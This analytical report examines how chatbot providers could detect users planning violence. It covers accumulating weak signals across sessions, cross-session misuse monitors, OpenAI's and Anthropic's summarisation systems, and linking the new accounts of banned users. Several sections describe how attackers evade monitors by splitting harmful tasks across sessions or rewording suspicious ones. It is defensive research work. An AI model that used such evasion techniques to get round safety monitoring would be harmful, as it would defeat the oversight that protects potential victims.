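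One reason to think chat logs mostly add noise is that some attackers need little research. Only six of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had researched the attack site, and nine had approached or watched their target, probably because many attacked people and places they already knew. Someone who plans to attack his own workplace doesn't need to ask a chatbot about the building's layout. Another reason is that harmless people may say more violent things to a chatbot than to a friend, because they expect no one to be frightened. If so, the same words would have a lower likelihood ratio in a chat than in a conversation with a friend.

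The first argument is stronger for preparation directed at a real person or place. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, reportedly asked on the day of her attack when school shootings happen. The second argument is stronger for grievances, anger and an interest in past killers, which are common among people who never attack anyone. No published study appears to compare attackers' chat logs with those of ordinary users, so the size of the difference is unknown. AI companies could measure part of it by having reviewers code a mix of known attackers' accounts and randomly sampled ordinary accounts for the eight behaviours, without telling them which were which. The companies would have few attackers to study, but they already hold the comparison group that the FBI lacked.

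## Adding up weak signals across conversations

Suppose a company did know the likelihood ratio of every signal in a user's chats. It could then combine them with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …*

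The prior odds express the base rate. The posterior odds take the signals into account.

In an invented example, the prior odds that a user is planning a shooting at his workplace are 1 to 10 million. (The earlier figure of 1 in 100,000, also invented, covered violence of any kind.) The user writes that he wants to hurt a named colleague, asks when she leaves the office, and asks how soon he could have a gun. If these signals have likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 10, their product is 10,000 and the posterior odds are 1 to 1,000. With the first signal alone, the odds would be 1 to 200,000.

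A system can keep the same result as a running score, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base-10 logarithms, this user's score starts at −7, rises by 1.7, 1.3 and 1, and ends at −3.

Evidence can also lower the score. The user's months of work on a thriller about an office shooting might have a ratio of one tenth, which would bring the odds down to 1 to 10,000. The absence of a signal lowers the score slightly too. If 40% of people who plan violence describe a grievance and 2% of others do, never mentioning one has a ratio of about 0.6. A system that records only alarming remarks therefore overstates the danger from almost everyone.

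Errors in the ratios also multiply. If each of the three ratios were really half as large, the odds would be 1 to 8,000. Because nobody has measured these ratios for chats, the formula is more useful for finding faults in a detector's design than for calculating the odds for a real person.

### Signals that repeat or complete each other

Simple multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, both among people who plan violence and among everyone else. Within each group, one signal must not make another more or less common. Signals in real conversations very often fail to meet this condition.

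Say a man complains about his manager in five sessions, and the first complaint has a likelihood ratio of 20. A system that treats each complaint as new evidence multiplies by 20 five times, which turns odds of 1 to 10 million into about 1 to 3. But people who have complained about a manager once tend to do it again, whatever they intend, so this method would make suspects of people who just complain often. If 90% of people planning violence and 60% of other people repeat the complaint each time, every later complaint has a ratio of only 1.5. The five together have a ratio of about 100, which makes the odds about 1 to 100,000.

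The same error occurs when two classifiers flag one sentence and the system counts two signals.

Dependence can also make a remark stronger evidence. The hypothetical user from the first section asked which entrance staff use at an office building. Couriers ask that too, so on its own the question has a ratio close to 1. Among people who have already raged about a manager and named that building as his workplace, the ratio might be 30. A system with one fixed ratio for each kind of remark would overrate the repeated complaints and underrate the question about the entrance.

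The system must use the likelihood ratio of each new signal *given the earlier ones*, but no table could list every combination. A language model that reads the two sessions together may detect that both refer to the same building. That is a good reason to use one here, although its judgement is harder to check than a multiplication.

### How long a signal should count

If signals never expire, a user's score depends heavily on how much they chat. If 1% of harmless sessions contain something that looks like a signal, about 95% of harmless users will have at least one on record after 300 sessions.

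One remedy is time decay, which reduces a signal's contribution to the running score as it ages. Suppose the half-life is 60 days and the three signals in the worked case are 120, 60 and 0 days old. Their ratios of 50, 20 and 10 become about 2.7, 4.5 and 10, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 84,000, compared with 1 to 1,000 without decay. A 30-day retention window is a cruder form of decay, in which a signal counts fully until day 30 and then disappears.

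Decay suits some signals better than others. Anger often passes, but someone who bought a gun in March probably still has it in May. In the German study of Islamist attackers, signs of violent intent appeared on average a year before the planned attack, so a short half-life would have left many of them with almost no weight.

Keeping every signal can also increase false alarms. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor for hacking spread across many accounts. In an early version, ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false alarms. They fixed this by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious examples. For violence, a sensible compromise might be to reduce the weight of moods quickly and of facts such as gun ownership slowly, but no published test compares such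 decay rates on violent intent.

### Three ways to use a user's history

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on hacking and other tasks that a user can split into harmless-looking parts. The best comparison of designs comes from Isak and Dressman. They first showed that, across nine models, harmful tasks succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when requested all at once and in 37.4% when split across separate sessions.

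They then built three detectors that use the same language model and the same list of harmful capabilities. These are things a user might get from the chatbot that could form part of an attack. Experts wrote the list and recorded which components each type of attack requires.

The first detector scores each session alone, using the model to classify it as malicious or benign from the chatbot's replies. In terms of Bayes' rule, the detector discards the running score after every session.

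The second approach converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measures how close the message is to descriptions of known attacks. It then gives the model the 20 closest messages from all sessions together for a single verdict. The model can detect connections among those 20, but it doesn't receive any of the other messages.

Which messages a system keeps makes a big difference. The simplest method is to keep the latest ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that storing up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts remained more effective than this when the history also contained many harmless prompts. This matters for detecting violent intent because someone planning an attack presumably still asks about ordinary things such as recipes and homework.

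The third detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory. After each session, the model fills in a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every listed capability that the chatbot's replies provided. Magnet joins the rows with the logical operation OR, so the inventory has a one wherever any session had one. It flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components of any attack. Here is an invented example with four components:

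| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Session 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Session 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Session 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Inventory** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user has two of the four components. Session 2 didn't change that because it only repeated component A, and a hundred harmless sessions wouldn't change it either. A reviewer can also see which components led to a flag, which is harder with a single verdict from a model.

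### How well the inventory works

Isak and Dressman ran the detectors on 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and other material. The other material included failed attack attempts and real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. The table's last column is calculated from precision, assuming that half of the scenarios were attacks. Magnet's precision is calculated from its other two scores.

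| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each session alone** | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 25 |
| **Compression** | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 17 |
| **Magnet** | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 21 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one session. Compression raises recall by 27 percentage points, and Magnet adds three more. If about 168 of the scenarios were attacks, those three points amount to about five attacks, which is too few to show that an inventory is generally better.

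Magnet had a clearer advantage in the test of duplicates. Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks and copied one session of each up to 25 times, to see whether repeated material would push other evidence out of the compressed history. Compression's recall was 59% without copies, peaked at 71% with 15, and fell to 43% with 25. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%.

With only 100 attacks, each of these figures could be off by about ten points. Copies shouldn't affect an OR operation, so the variation in Magnet's results is probably noise and suggests how much noise there was. The fall in compression's recall is larger and has an obvious cause, since copies of the same message can fill the 20 places. But removing duplicates before choosing the 20 messages might fix much of that without an inventory. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three detectors.

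#### Would an inventory catch someone planning violence?

Magnet was not built for this purpose. It tracks capability and ignores intent, because a user can easily give a false reason for a request, while what the chatbot provided is on record. That makes sense for phishing, where the attacker needs working web pages and emails, but violence often requires little or nothing from a chatbot. The hypothetical user's grievance is in his own messages, which Magnet doesn't read. His inventory would be almost empty, because the replies he received probably contained only some sympathy, some opening hours and a public fact about gun law.

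The OR operation also discards information that threat assessors want. Fixation and energy bursts both show up as repetition, but an inventory records one mention and fifty the same way. It also doesn't give older signals less weight, and it has no way to remove a component if the user turns out to have been writing fiction.

Isak and Dressman suggest running intent detection as a separate layer. They also propose keeping a record of how a user's state develops over time, such as a worsening delusion or crisis, so that someone can intervene early. Such a record could list a named target, access to a weapon and a planned date, along with the day the user mentioned each one. Nobody appears to have tested such a record for detecting violent intent.

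Magnet's test covered only two harms, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon. It assumed that each attacker used one user ID and left attackers with several accounts to later work. The largest difference from real use is the balanced test set. A likelihood ratio of 21 turns the set's even odds into 21 to 1, giving the precision of about 95%. If the starting odds were 1 to 10 million, the same ratio would raise them to only about 1 to 480,000.

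### When more history makes detection worse

A company with a powerful model might take a simpler approach and give the model the user's entire history at once. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 synthetic scenarios containing about 1,100 sessions. Twenty-six scenarios contain an attack on or through an AI agent, such as a gradual theft of company data. Fourteen contain only ordinary work. The other 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request to approve.

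The benchmark has two versions. In the first, every attack includes at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. For the second, another model reworded the suspicious sessions to sound more innocent. After the rewording, the model that judged the sessions rated none of them as suspicious by itself in 12 of the 26 attacks.

Azarafrooz ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on each session alone, on the whole log at once, and on 50 messages that a ranking program had picked because they stood out from the rest.

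| Input to the model | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each session alone** | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| **Whole log** | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| **50 selected messages** | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did no better at catching attacks when it read the whole log than when it read single sessions, even though the whole log contained all the evidence. Lack of space can't explain this, because the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, where a few odd requests among dozens of ordinary ones look like noise in routine work. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged a session when it read that session alone but did not flag the full log containing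 it.

Reading the whole log did catch five of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked suspicious. The three methods miss different attacks, so a company could run them all. Together they caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks, but the company would also get the false alarms of all three.

Judging sessions one by one caused the most false alarms, probably because each session is another chance for a mistake. One wrong verdict is enough to flag a scenario, and the harmless scenarios have about 17 sessions each. An error rate of little more than 1% per session could produce the three false alarms on ordinary work. The risk is greater for the heavy user with 300 sessions.

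The two studies conflict less than they appear to, although these results seem to favour the kind of compression that Isak and Dressman criticise. Azarafrooz did not test an inventory. Isak and Dressman modelled their compression detector on Azarafrooz's, but kept 20 messages instead of 50 and selected them by similarity to known attacks. Both studies found that cross-session evidence helps if it is filtered first.

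The samples are small, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat the results as "directional". Catching 19 of 26 attacks is consistent with a true detection rate of about 54% to 86%, and catching 13 of 26 with a rate of about 32% to 68%. All the models came from one company, and nobody tuned the prompts.

Violent intent is also harder to detect because the 50 messages reach the model in order of rank, not time, so the model can't easily tell whether someone is getting angrier or calming down. Timing also determines whether a flag is useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts a flag as correct only if it comes after the evidence has appeared and before the user carries out the harm.

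#### Adding scores from many accounts

Brown and colleagues' monitor comes closer to adding up weak signals. It gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and groups requests with similar meaning, whichever account they come from. Within each group, it removes duplicates and adds the highest scores. When the sum passes a threshold and enough individual scores are high, a language model examines the group. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

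With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly blocking something in about 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that scored each conversation alone caught 75% with a similar false alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one caught 55%, with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each one about a planned attack.

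Grouping by topic suits a hacking campaign, in which many accounts work on the same target. A monitor for violent intent that grouped this way could combine a thousand strangers who hate their managers and treat their anger as one person's. It would have to group by person first, which requires account linking when someone uses several accounts.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

The studies so far describe prototypes, but OpenAI already uses a form of compression in ChatGPT, called safety summaries. When OpenAI announced them in May 2026, it said that a model trained for safety reasoning writes them. The summaries are intended for rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and are separate from the memory feature that lets ChatGPT recall a user's job or taste in food.

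If the hypothetical user's March session led to such a note, the note might record that he blames a named manager for ruining his life and that he gave the manager's workplace. When he asks about the staff entrance in April, ChatGPT would have both the note and the question. OpenAI trained it to respond to such context by calming the user down, withholding details or suggesting safer alternatives.

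The March session probably wouldn't lead to a note, though. The user was angry but didn't threaten anyone, and OpenAI reserves the summaries for rare cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write one, how much earlier context it should include and how long ChatGPT should consider it, but the announcement doesn't include those rules. If the bar for writing a note is high, the summaries work best for someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose early messages were alarming on their own. The model may never write a first note about someone whose signals are all weak, which would leave later notes nothing to build on.

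#### What a 52% improvement means

OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% when the user might hurt other people and by 39% when the danger was suicide or self-harm. In tests within one long conversation, the gain was 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

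OpenAI did not give the starting points for these improvements. An improvement of 52% could mean going from 10% safe responses to about 15%, which would be a poor safeguard, or from 60% to about 91%, which would be a fairly good one. If the figure is a relative gain, the starting point can't have been higher than about 66%, since the result can't exceed 100%. That would mean ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these test cases before the update. By the same reasoning, its starting point for harm to others within a single conversation could have been as high as 86%. The gain across conversations may be larger only because the starting point was worse, as one would expect if ChatGPT previously had no notes from earlier sessions.

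The results also don't measure how the summaries affect harmless users who resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but most everyday chats have nothing to do with violence. A better test would count how often ChatGPT became needlessly guarded with crime writers, worried parents and people who are furious after losing a job.

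#### How accurate are the notes?

The model was evidently better at selecting safety-relevant information than at reporting it accurately. In more than 4,000 evaluations, its summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

OpenAI did not publish the distribution of scores behind the 4.34 average, so readers can't tell how serious the errors were. Two-thirds of the notes could have scored 4 because of a small slip and the rest 5, which would be little cause for worry. But the average would be about the same if one in six notes were badly wrong and scored 1, and the rest scored 5.

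An error in a note can do more harm than an error in a single reply, because ChatGPT may rely on the note in later sessions. For example, a user might ask how a character in his story would get a rifle, and the note might record that the user wants a rifle. A later question about an office building would then look like a second signal, even though the first was a recording error. A system could limit the damage by linking each note to the passage it came from and checking that passage before relying on the note.

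#### Do human reviewers get the notes?

OpenAI describes the summaries only as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies. It does not mention sending them to human reviewers, and it is unclear whether a new summary can trigger a flag. Reviewers consider patterns in a user's behaviour over time, but they may find these in the conversations themselves.

If the summaries stay within ChatGPT, the chatbot might treat a user with caution for weeks while nobody at OpenAI knows why. If reviewers receive the summaries, they could save hours of reading, but they would also need the original messages, given the factuality score.

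OpenAI has since extended its use of earlier chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a 30 October post in which OpenAI said ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information that people could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of violence.

OpenAI plans to pause an account temporarily once ChatGPT has ended several of its chats over violence. This simple count captures fixation that an inventory would miss. But if the same misunderstanding ends three chats about one horror novel, it counts as three pieces of evidence. A temporary pause is a fairly mild response to such a mistake, and a person who reads the chats before any harsher step could correct it.

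### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic has described a system that produces reports for human reviewers from the start. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how the company monitored a new feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Some abuse of that feature can't be seen in a single interaction. For example, a request to click a button may be part of a website test or one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser.

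The system works in two stages. First, a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), though the original may run to hundreds of thousands. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and any effects outside the chat. Second, a model writes a report on a set of summaries, usually all from a single user. It can cover hundreds at once because they fit into one context window. The report describes the kinds of use, assesses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions.

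Reviewers from Anthropic's Safeguards team read the report first. If they agree that it points to a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a good precaution because the model cites passages that suggest a violation, and a reviewer who read only those might miss the chapter drafts that explain them.

Sumers and colleagues compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. Those figures include summaries with minor faults. The reports on a user's overall behaviour were harder to grade because they contain more inference. The team found them "highly reliable" in practice but gives no figure.

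The system also flagged some problems that its instructions did not describe, including attempts to buy components for explosives. This is an advantage over Magnet, which can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. However, apart from activity by known testers, the worst confirmed abuse was advertising spam, so the system's record provides little evidence of how well it detects violent users.

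Its weak point for detecting violent intent is the first stage, where the model summarises each interaction before later ones can reveal which details matter. It might reduce the April session to "asked about a building's opening hours", which is accurate and seems complete, but leave out the address that connects the building to the manager. A 98% score for completeness doesn't rule this out, because the reviewers compared each summary only with the interaction it summarised. A summariser could keep names, places and dates even when they look unimportant, but the service would then store more about people who have done nothing wrong.

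### Clio and the systems that followed

Hierarchical summarisation usually follows one user through many sessions. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and a program adds simpler ones, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio turns the topic descriptions into embeddings and sorts similar conversations into clusters.
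3. A model gives each cluster a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by features such as how concerning the conversations are.

Clio correctly categorized 94% of about 20,000 synthetic chats whose topics were known. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to repeat it often.

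Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For safety work like this, authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts, but Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

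A lone attacker doesn't form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns such as "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio could still help detect violent intent indirectly, by showing where classifiers go wrong. Anthropic compared its classifiers' flags with a model's rating of how concerning each cluster was. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Some of that role-play may have been harmless, but Anthropic can use such a large difference between the flags and the rating to decide where to check its classifiers.

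A company could also use a tool like Clio to measure how common each signal on its list is among harmless users, which is one of the two figures needed for each missing likelihood ratio. Almost all users are harmless, so the share of all users who describe a grievance against a named person, for example, is very close to the share of harmless users who do. The company could measure this without identifying anyone or having reviewers code accounts by hand.

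Later work has tried to overcome some of Clio's limits. Brown and colleagues point out that re-sorting all past conversations for each new request is too slow and expensive for live monitoring. Their monitor instead compares each request with existing clusters, which adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can leak from Clio's summaries.

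OpenAI's developer documentation now includes Private Safety Processing, its automated checks for business customers whose data it does not keep. OpenAI's staff can't tell from an alert's category and severity whether it concerns a threat or a chapter of a novel. To find out, they depend on the customer, who can investigate the alert and decide whether to share the conversations.

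## Recognising a banned user who returns

All the methods for adding up signals assume that the company knows which sessions belong to the same person. A ban can break that connection, because a banned person who opens another account starts with an empty history. The company can't use what it learned from the first account until it links the two. OpenAI missed that link in the Tumbler Ridge case.

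To link two accounts, the company compares their details and works out how unlikely the match would be if the accounts belonged to different people. It does not need to judge what anyone intends.

### What can tie two accounts together

A detail is useful for recognising a returning user if it is distinctive (few other people share it) and stable (the same person still shows it months later). The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

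| Evidence | How distinctive | How stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Phone number** | Very, though a family may share one | Often lasts for years, but phone companies reassign old numbers |
| **Payment card** | Very, though relatives may pay with the same card | Lasts until the bank replaces it; many free users have no card on file |
| **Device and browser fingerprint** | High for an unusual set-up, low for a popular phone with factory settings | Weeks or months, because updates change it |
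| **Network address** | Low to moderate, since a household or a whole school may share one | Low to moderate, since internet providers often assign new ones |
| **Timing** | Low, since millions of people are online on weekday evenings | Moderate, since it follows work, school and sleep |
| **Writing style** | Moderate with many messages, low with few | Moderate, since people write differently for different tasks |
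| **Repeated topics** | Low for common subjects, high for a rare combination | Lasts as long as the interest does |

A device and browser fingerprint combines technical details such as the browser version, screen size, language and time zone. Each of these is common, but the combination may be rare.

A company can check a phone number, card, device fingerprint or network address almost as soon as someone signs up. Writing style and topics help only after the person has used the new account for a while, which is a serious weakness when the concern is violence.

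How hard it is to recognise a returning user depends largely on who they are. Professional scammers expect bans and plan for them, but someone who is angry or in crisis may simply sign up again on the same phone, and ordinary identifiers could then be enough to recognise them.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Statistical agencies had a similar problem long before chatbots existed. They wanted to recognise the same person in two files, such as a census and a health register, even when names were misspelled or people had moved house. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the problem a mathematical form that analysts still use. The definitions here follow *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to Splink, which is free software from Britain's Ministry of Justice.

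Each detail has two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the detail agrees if both records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people.

Stability raises *m*, and distinctiveness lowers *u*. For example, about 10,000 dates of birth fall within a thirty-year span, so two strangers in that age range share one about once in 10,000 comparisons. Each agreement adds points to a score:

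*score = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …*

This is Bayes' rule again, with *m/u* as the likelihood ratio. Because the logarithms are in base 2, each point doubles the odds. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 7 means a probability of about 99%.

#### An invented case

A service has banned a person who also owns one of its 100 million other accounts. Before any comparison, the odds that a given account is theirs are 1 to 100 million. One account is then found to match the banned account on three details.

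| Evidence | m | u | Points | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any comparison** | – | – | −26.6 | 1 to 100 million |
| **Same fingerprint** | 0.8 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | 1 to 12,500 |
| **Same region** | 0.7 | 0.01 | +6.1 | about 1 to 180 |
| **Same phone number** | 0.3 | 0.0000001 | +21.5 | about 17,000 to 1 |

The odds are only 1 to 180, even though just one stranger in 10,000 shares the fingerprint, because there are 100 million strangers. About 10,000 of them have the same fingerprint, and about 100 of those are also in the same region. The banned person's own account has only a 56% chance of matching both details, so a company that acted on them would hit about 100 wrong accounts and might still miss the right one.

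The matching phone number greatly changes the result, even though this person would reuse it only 30% of the time. A coincidental match is so unlikely that a shared number adds more to the score than the other two details together. A different number would be only weak evidence that the account belongs to someone else. Its ratio would be about 0.7, which would lower the account's score by half a point.

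The trade-off is clearer with more banned users. Suppose the service has banned 10,000 people, each of whom has opened one new account. Linking accounts by phone number alone finds 3,000 of them but also makes about 100,000 false merges, because the service is comparing 10,000 banned accounts with 100 million others. Requiring all three details to match produces almost no false merges but finds only about 1,700 of the returning users.

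Fellegi and Sunter dealt with this by allowing three decisions: the records match, they don't match, or the evidence is insufficient. A company can set two thresholds in the same way. It might automatically link pairs of accounts that score above the higher one, ignore pairs below the lower one and have a person look at the rest.

#### Where the calculation goes wrong

The method assumes that the details are independent, but they often aren't. A fingerprint that includes a language and a time zone already reveals something about the region. If one in ten strangers with the same fingerprint lives in the same region, instead of one in a hundred, the first two details bring the odds to only about 1 to 1,800.

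Using an average *u* can also produce misleading scores. One stranger in 500 might share the fingerprint of a popular phone, while only one in a million might share that of an old computer with unusual settings. With an *m* of 0.8, a match on the phone's fingerprint adds about 9 points and a match on the computer's adds about 20. A company can reduce this error by counting how many accounts show each value and calculating a separate *u* for it.

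### When two people look like one

The *u* in the formula describes random strangers, so it doesn't fit relatives or classmates. In the invented case, the banned user might be a teenager whose brother opens an account on the family tablet and gives the same parent's phone number. The brother's account matches on all three details, so the method puts the odds that he is the banned user at 17,000 to 1.

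The evidence shows only that the account comes from that household. If four people use the tablet and each is equally likely to have opened the account, the odds that it was the teenager are 1 to 3. More household details, such as a shared card or home network, would raise the score further without telling the brothers apart.

Schools have the same problem on a larger scale. A thousand students may use identical laptops, set up by the same technician, on one network. If the company bans one student, every classmate who signs up afterwards matches that student's fingerprint, address and region, and may also be online at the same hours. Offices, libraries and mobile networks produce similar groups of matching users. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) lists shared addresses as a source of error in the manual search for returning users.

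When hundreds of accounts share an IP address, a company can give that match little weight. A shared household is harder to recognise, because two accounts on one tablet could belong to two siblings or to one banned user who has returned. To tell the difference, the company needs details specific to a person, such as a date of birth, a writing style or a recurring subject.

However, matching accounts by topic can also wrongly link different people. Two strangers fascinated by the same school shooting may ask very similar questions. If a company treats that shared interest as evidence that they are the same person, it may link a curious student to a banned account that contained threats. A reviewer would then read the student's questions in light of someone else's threats.

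#### How one wrong link spreads

Errors grow when a company links accounts in chains. If account A shares a phone number with B, and B shares a payment card with C, a system that follows every link puts all three in one group, even though A and C have nothing in common. In graph theory, such a group is called a *connected component*.

Niverthi and colleagues used connected components to clean up Wikipedia's records of people who ran several accounts. The graph had 157,067 accounts and 158,106 links, and it split into 18,707 separate groups averaging about eight accounts each. Wikipedia's moderators had verified the cases behind those links. If a program built the graph from shared addresses instead, one wrong link could merge two groups of that size and attribute the behaviour of eight accounts to the owner of eight others.

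Social networks also use graphs of friendships to find fake accounts. A person who creates a thousand fake profiles can easily connect them to each other but has more trouble making friends with real people, so the fakes tend to form a cluster with few links to everyone else. This method is much less useful for a chatbot, whose users normally have no friends list. It is also designed to find large networks of fakes, and a banned person who comes back may have only two accounts.

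### What social platforms have learned

#### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to study ban evasion because its edits are public and its moderators record which accounts they believe belong to the same person. Niverthi and colleagues extracted 8,551 pairs from those records, each made up of a banned account and the one its owner opened afterwards. They used only people's activity on the site, not private identifiers such as network or email addresses.

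Half of the returning users in these pairs came back within about five days, but the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. A company could therefore search hardest in the first week, but it would miss many people if it stopped then. Privacy considerations partly determine how long it may keep the identifiers for later searches.

Shared interests were a much better sign of a match than similar names. On average, the two accounts in a real pair shared 12% of their combined list of edited pages, compared with 0.01% for unrelated pairs of misbehaving accounts. Usernames were only slightly more similar within real pairs than within unrelated ones.

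Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple statistical models for three tasks. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict at the time of a ban who will return** | Banned users with no known return | 0.78 |
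| **Recognise a returning user after three edits** | Harmless new users | 0.85 |
| **Recognise a returning user once the new account has misbehaved** | Other misbehaving users | 0.90 |

The first result is surprising because the model had to predict future behaviour. Users who later returned had been active for a median of 18 days before their ban, compared with four hours for other banned users, and had sworn less. They seem to have been more committed to the site and less obviously disruptive.

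In about a third of the pairs, the second account lasted longer than the first. These users' later edits overlapped with their earlier ones even more than the other users' did, and the model recognised both groups about equally well.

Timing alone did about as well as chance in the second task, with an AUC of 0.50. But Niverthi and colleagues had chosen comparison accounts created at about the same time as the real ones, which removed much of the information that timing could provide. For a chatbot company, a new account created soon after a ban may still be a sign that the banned user has returned.

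In a final test, the model received a known returning user and about 50 recently banned accounts, one of which belonged to the same user. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right account always comes first, was 0.97. A random order would score about 0.09. The right account was among the top five 99% of the time.

That is an excellent result, but the problem is much easier than the one a chatbot company faces. The model only had to pick the user's earlier banned account from a short list known to contain it, and it had the new account's whole history up to the point when that account was banned too. A chatbot company may have to compare each new user with many thousands of banned accounts, and nearly all new users will match none of them.

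The sample also includes only people whom Wikipedia's moderators caught, so it misses those who returned and did something completely different. If moderators caught people because they went back to the same pages, the study would naturally find that returning users do this. Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators not to penalise anyone on suspicion alone, and would reserve such tools for egregious cases.

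#### Reddit and Twitch

Volunteer moderators on Reddit can ban people from the communities they moderate. Moderators identified only about 10% of ban evaders, according to a figure from Reddit that Niverthi and colleagues cite. Reddit has since given moderators a Ban Evasion Filter, which automatically filters posts and comments from people it suspects of evading a community's ban.

Reddit's own staff also act against whole accounts. In two reporting periods around late 2024, Reddit recorded 273,511 and 186,739 account sanctions for ban evasion, but received only 15,167 and 14,555 reports of it. One report can lead to several accounts, but a gap this wide suggests that Reddit's systems find most of the sanctioned accounts without a report. The figures don't show how many of the sanctions were mistakes.

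The livestreaming site Twitch sorts suspected ban evaders into "likely" and "possible", according to the BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users*. If the label is "likely", only the streamer and the moderators see the person's chat messages. They can ban the person, keep monitoring them or leave the restriction in place. If the label is "possible", the messages appear as usual and the moderators get a warning. Silicon Republic reported that the tool never bans anyone by itself, because Twitch expects it to miss some evaders and flag some people who aren't evading a ban.

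Twitch's design is close to Fellegi and Sunter's three decisions, and it attaches a mild response to each level of uncertainty. If Twitch wrongly links someone to a banned account, a few of that person's chat messages may be hidden. An AI company could borrow the design by making the chatbot more careful after a possible link and having a reviewer confirm the link before anyone combined the two records. It would need far better evidence before telling the police that an account belonged to a person it had banned for threats.

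Twitch and Reddit also have an advantage that AI services lack: moderators who know their communities and may recognise a familiar voice.

### Recognising people by what they write

A returning user's writing might match the banned account's even if the technical details don't. Several studies from 2026 tested whether software can identify who wrote a message to a chatbot, or link two online accounts by their content.

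#### Style in short prompts

In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) took 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Half of the messages were shorter than 98 characters. Their best system correctly identified the author of a single message 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

A user's choice of words was a better clue to who they were than the meaning of the message. Ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, did much worse, picking the right author only 25% of the time. Patel and colleagues explain that style varies within one person as well as between people. Someone asking for code, for example, writes shorter and more commanding sentences than when asking for a fact.

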